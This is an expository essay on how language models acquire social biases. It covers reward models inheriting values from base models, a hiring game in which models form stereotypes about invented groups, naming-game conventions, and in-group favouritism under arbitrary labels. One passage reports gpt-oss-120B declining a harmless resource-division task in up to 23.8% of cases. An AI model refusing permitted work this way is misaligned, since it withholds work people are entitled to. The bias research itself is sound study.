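The example answers used in post-training are training text too. If people wrote those answers and a model learned a stereotype from them, the inheritance explanation would still be correct, but the source would be a small body of text written for a company. That would count only against the claim that the bias came from pretraining.

Raters can prefer one answer to another without writing anything, so the bias their ratings produce need not match an association in any text. The loss of hedging after preference training is probably an example. Calling this inheritance would stretch the term to cover anything people do to a model.

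Other parts of post-training are even further from human writing. Developers set rules for acceptable answers, use answers from other models as examples, and reward solutions that software can check. Even if a company removed every stereotype from its pretraining text, it could still introduce a bias through its instructions to raters.

Yet pretraining can also influence the ratings themselves, because developers usually build the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

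Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, such as "success", while those based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer trained a Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model on the same human preferences, the Llama model scored forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model scored forms of "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma base models, before any post-training.

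Pretraining can therefore influence the final assistant twice, through the probabilities it starts with and through the rewards meant to correct them. Suppose a base model is three times as likely to choose "freedom" as "love", and human raters have no preference. A reward model that reflected only the raters' judgements would leave the odds at three to one. But if the reward model also favours "freedom", scoring it β ln 3 higher than "love", where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the odds would rise to nine to one, strengthening the original bias.

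More human data can reduce this effect. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off, but it largely disappeared with about 100,000 or more pairs of rated answers. Reward models built from Qwen still differed after 100,000 pairs. In another team's reward models, a large gap between Llama and Gemma persisted after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

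A preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a prejudice against a group, and Christian and colleagues did not test whether these reward models treat men and women differently. They also could not trace the preferences to particular text. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training method as well as in training text, so the experiment is better evidence that values can pass from a pretrained model to its reward model than that they came from the training text.

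## Biases that form without any text about the groups

People can start to favour one group over another within minutes of first hearing about either. In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel demonstrated this with "minimal groups", whose members share only an arbitrary label. In the classic task, researchers randomly assign participants to group A or group B and have them divide resources between two people, often one from each group. Participants know only which group each person is in, yet they tend to give more to the one from their own group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) adapts this task for AI agents.

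Those participants favour a group they belong to. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, showed that people can also form false beliefs about groups they don't belong to, even with no earlier opinion of them. This happens because people return to the groups they had good results with before, so they never find out that the other groups are just as good.

### A short run of hiring choices

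Suppose an employer can hire from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and that 90% of each group would do the job well. The employer doesn't know this, and estimates each group's success rate as

(successes + 1) / (hires + 2)

The employer's estimate for every group starts at 1/2. If the first hire is a Tufa who does well, the estimate for the Tufa rises to 2/3, and a second success raises it to 3/4. The other estimates stay at 1/2 because the employer has learned nothing about those groups.

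Bai, Fiske and Griffiths simulated choosers that use a standard method called Thompson sampling. Such a chooser picks each group with a probability equal to the chance, given the results so far, that this group is the best one. In the example, the probabilities for the next hire are:

| Results so far | Tufa | Aima | Reku | Weki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One Tufa succeeded | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
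| A second Tufa succeeded | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Then an Aima failed | 57% | 5% | 19% | 19% |

After the employer happened to hire one of the few Aimas who would fail, the chance of hiring another fell from 17% to 5%. Hiring a few Aimas who succeed would correct the bad impression, but the employer is now unlikely to do so.

People behave similarly. In an online game set in the imaginary Toma City, participants chose a business partner from one of these groups 40 times. On average, they chose their favourite group 22 times and their least favourite 5 times. They then estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help them. Their average estimates ranged from 86 for the highest-rated group to 42 for the lowest, although the true figure was 90 for all four. When the program assigned partners at random, the average estimates ranged only from 93 to 76.

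In a second experiment, some participants only watched another person's choices and results. They estimated a slightly larger difference between the groups than people who had made the choices themselves. Lopsided evidence was therefore enough to produce the false beliefs, even in people who had no decisions of their own to justify.

The same researchers later extended the game to 20 real jobs in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. Jobs differ in status and in how much trust they require, and people generalise between similar ones. After a Tufa does well as a doctor, for example, people are more inclined to hire a Tufa as a vet. Participants ended up hiring different groups for different kinds of work, which led them to form stereotypes more complex than "good" or "bad", such as seeing a group as competent but cold.

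### Language models in the hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the hiring game. Each model acted as a consultant to the mayor of Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, it saw a vacancy and four candidates, one from each group. It recommended one candidate and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job.

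The jobs fell into four classes according to how people usually see them. Doctors seem competent and warm, lawyers competent but less warm, childcare aides warm but less competent, and janitors neither. The researchers measured how far a model confined each group to particular classes with a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average of H over the four groups, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires in each class. If a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, H is 2 and the group contributes 0 to the index. If they are all in one class, H is 0 and the group contributes 2.

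| Who hired | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely spread evenly across the classes. A group would score 0.84 if its hires were split 70%, 20% and 10% among three classes, and 1.39 if they were split 85% and 15% between two.

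A model that almost always hired Tufas would also score high on the index, because a group with a single hire has all its hires in one class and contributes the full 2. This would be unequal treatment, but not a stereotype about which group suits which job.

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones did. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku's. On single-question benchmarks such as BBQ, by contrast, newer models usually look less biased. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw more conclusions from past results, which helps with most tasks but makes them quicker to generalise about a group. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

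### Could the names have suggested the jobs?

Invented names can still carry associations. Tufa, for instance, is a kind of limestone. The four names have also appeared since 2022 in published research that contains claims about the groups. Before playing, some participants in the original game read that "Rekus are wealthy and very generous to their neighbors". A model may have learned from this research.

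Wu and colleagues tested whether names decided who got which job by comparing each group's jobs across 30 runs. If they did, the same group should get the same jobs every time. The comparison used a measure that is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group's typical jobs changed considerably from run to run.

The researchers also asked five of the models to fill a single vacancy without giving them any earlier results. They did this 20 times for each job and calculated the index from all 400 answers. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, depending on the model and the prompt. Random choice would produce an index of only about 0.02 or 0.03 across 400 answers. The researchers instead compare their values with 0.25, the index for random choice across 40 hires, and point out that they are lower.

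By that stricter standard, some models had a slight initial lean, most clearly Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. It had the highest index without earlier results (0.23), and its groups' jobs changed least between runs (0.30). The names, or the order in which the prompt listed them, probably explain part of its high score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the index without earlier results was 0.04 and the difference between runs was 0.60, so the names explain very little of its sorting.

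Another objection is that models learn from text which jobs have high status or call for warmth. They surely do, but that information is about jobs, not about Aimas. A learned similarity between bankers and lawyers may help a model extend a conclusion about Aimas from one job to the other, but the conclusion doesn't come from that similarity. The models also may not have needed the information, because the prompt listed the 20 jobs in four lines, one for each class.

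In a second experiment, without the jobs or the invented names, the models chose Canadian cities for refugees from four very small indigenous peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus. As before, the models sorted the groups, this time by region, and the cities chosen for each group varied between runs.

### What reduced the sorting

Having models reason before each choice usually reduced the index slightly, but the reduction was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference for three of the four models. It lowered Qwen's index, but only to 0.91.

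Lowering every candidate's chance of success from 90% to 10% worked better. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a chooser who keeps failing has no early success to repeat. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when the model reasoned first, but remained at 1.23 when it answered directly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it sorted the groups less than random choice would, but its index rose to 0.82 when the researchers gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%.

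In the resettlement task, more information about the refugees also helped. Adding their age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding their hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, though neither is obviously relevant to where someone should live.

Telling the models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, sometimes reduced the sorting, but much less than paying for variety did. The researchers offered a bonus on top of the point for a successful hire:

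bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

Suppose a model has hired one Tufa for a class of job and believes that Tufas succeed 90% of the time and Wekis 50%. Another Tufa is worth 0.9 points plus a bonus of 0.5, or 1.4, and a first Weki is worth 0.5 plus a bonus of 1, or 1.5, so the Weki is the better choice. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini sorted the groups less than random choice would. But if groups do suit different jobs, perhaps because they differ in education, the bonus reduces the number of successful hires.

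### A preference that appears only in company

A preference can also develop when models interact. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of a model played a "naming game". In each round, two random copies each chose a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each copy had a record of only its own last five rounds, and the prompt did not mention a wider population.

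The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter. Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if all were equally attractive. This happened even with models that showed no significant preference in their first choice.

The researchers traced one such case, in which copies of Llama 3.1 70B chose between Q and M. The share choosing M was 50.8% in the first round, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. After that, M appeared in more of the successful rounds the copies remembered, so they chose it even more often.

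The lean came from how the model responded to mixed results. A copy that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while a copy that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would have given the same figure in both cases. The single model therefore had a bias, but it showed only after the model had a history to react to, so a test of one model with an empty memory would miss it.

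Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, argue that the models recognise the game from their training text and reproduce the conventions described there. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model can't work out which letter should win just from knowing the game. The winning letters also differed between models, and all the models they asked answered that they were playing against one partner.

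This is a good answer to the claim that models recalled the outcome, but they may still have learned something about the letters. When the list contained the whole alphabet, single copies overwhelmingly chose A. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) names groups after colours instead of letters because letters can suggest grades or a ranking. Text could have given models a similar but weaker preference for M over Q that shows only when they are undecided. The naming game is therefore weaker evidence than the hiring game that a bias came from something other than the training text. It also concerns letters, and Ashery and colleagues leave norms about gender and race to future research.

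Their results held in models without fine-tuning as well, so post-training is not necessary for this kind of collective preference.

### Giving models an arbitrary label

Models' completions of "We are" and "They are" suggest that human writing teaches them to favour "we" over "they". If so, they might favour any group that a prompt assigns them to. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested this on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with names such as Blue and Gold, which Chen reassigned for each new set of copies.

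In one version of the task, a copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep nothing. In another, it could keep points for itself, so giving had a cost. Some copies knew only the labels. Others also had a record of ten earlier rounds of giving. The table shows how many more points went to the copy's own group because of the label, and how many the record added:

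| Model | Label, free giving | Label, costly giving | Added by the record, costly giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, most models strongly favoured their own group based on a meaningless label. The effect shrank when giving had a cost. Small changes in wording also affected the results. With GPT-4.1 mini, deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" more than halved the share of answers that gave all ten points to one side. Chen thinks free giving invites a model to act out its group membership.

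Chen tested the record's effect by replacing it with invented records. When the members of each group had favoured their own in these records, all 15 OpenAI models also favoured their own group, by up to 9 points. When everyone had divided the points evenly, the models' favouritism was at most 1.6 points. When a copy's own group had favoured the other group, the copy also favoured the other group. When a member of the other group had been generous to the copy and a member of its own group had been stingy, the 11 stronger models favoured the generous outsider.

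Chen concludes that the models have no fixed preference for their own group and copy whatever its members have done. For example, GPT-6 Astra almost always split the points evenly in the ordinary game, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after seeing a record in which both groups had favoured themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own, possibly because of post-training. The conclusion is less certain for the smaller models, because rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of the record in some of them.

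Other tests with arbitrary labels are harder to interpret. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B declined to divide resources between groups in up to 23.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. When it did answer, it modestly favoured its own group, with an index of 0.215 to 0.248 in the canonical version of the experiment and 0.134 to 0.146 in a counterfactual version. This drop is consistent with the model partly recalling a famous result. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) replaces the labels with personas that are more or less similar to the model's own, so its groups are not arbitrary.

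### Inheriting a disposition

Interpreting these experiments requires distinguishing the content of a bias from a disposition to form biases. The content is the group and what the bias attributes to it, such as nursing to women. A disposition can produce biases about any group, such as a tendency to judge a whole group, like the Aimas, by the first member hired. People usually state the inheritance explanation as a claim about content.

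In the hiring game, most of the content of the model's bias came from the results it saw while playing. Its training text didn't have to connect Wekis with washing dishes, and in the next run the model might assign that job to the Tufa. Repeating the game could therefore help distinguish the two sources of bias, because content inherited from training text should recur across runs and often across models, while content produced by a disposition should change with the early results.

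The tendency to generalize about a group could still come from human writing. Novels, news reports and online arguments often include people who judge a group by the first member they meet, and a model has to learn this habit to predict what they will say next. It could then apply the habit to groups it has never read about. Mistral may have done this when "all" was often its best-fitting quantifier for negative generics about the invented craguils.

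Research on bias may be another source of bias in language models. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen reports of human behaviour that clearly did not reflect what the people wanted, and the models still followed the behaviour. They warn that scientific papers about biases could lead language models to adopt the biases the papers describe. Because the reports were in the prompt, the experiments don't show that models pick up biases this way in pretraining.

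The checks on the hiring game can't rule out that models learned this behavior from text about the original experiment. A model trained on accounts of that experiment could imitate its participants by settling on a different arrangement in each run, and it would still pass both tests of whether the names suggested the jobs. Ashery and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the ultimatum game, a famous experiment about dividing money. When they informally questioned models about it in 2024, most produced answers attributing their choices to the existing literature.

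Bai, Fiske and Griffiths simulated choosers that processed no text but still formed false impressions by pursuing rewards. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which language models playing gambling games fixated on the first option that paid off. These games involved no social groups, which suggests that the models have a general tendency to rely on early success. They could have learned it from many kinds of text, or from later training that rewards quick generalisation.

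Researchers could look for the source of the bias by training models from scratch, some on text with stories of hasty judgements about groups and others on text without them, and then having the models play the hiring game. But the older and smaller models sorted the groups least, so a model small enough to train repeatedly may not show the bias at all.
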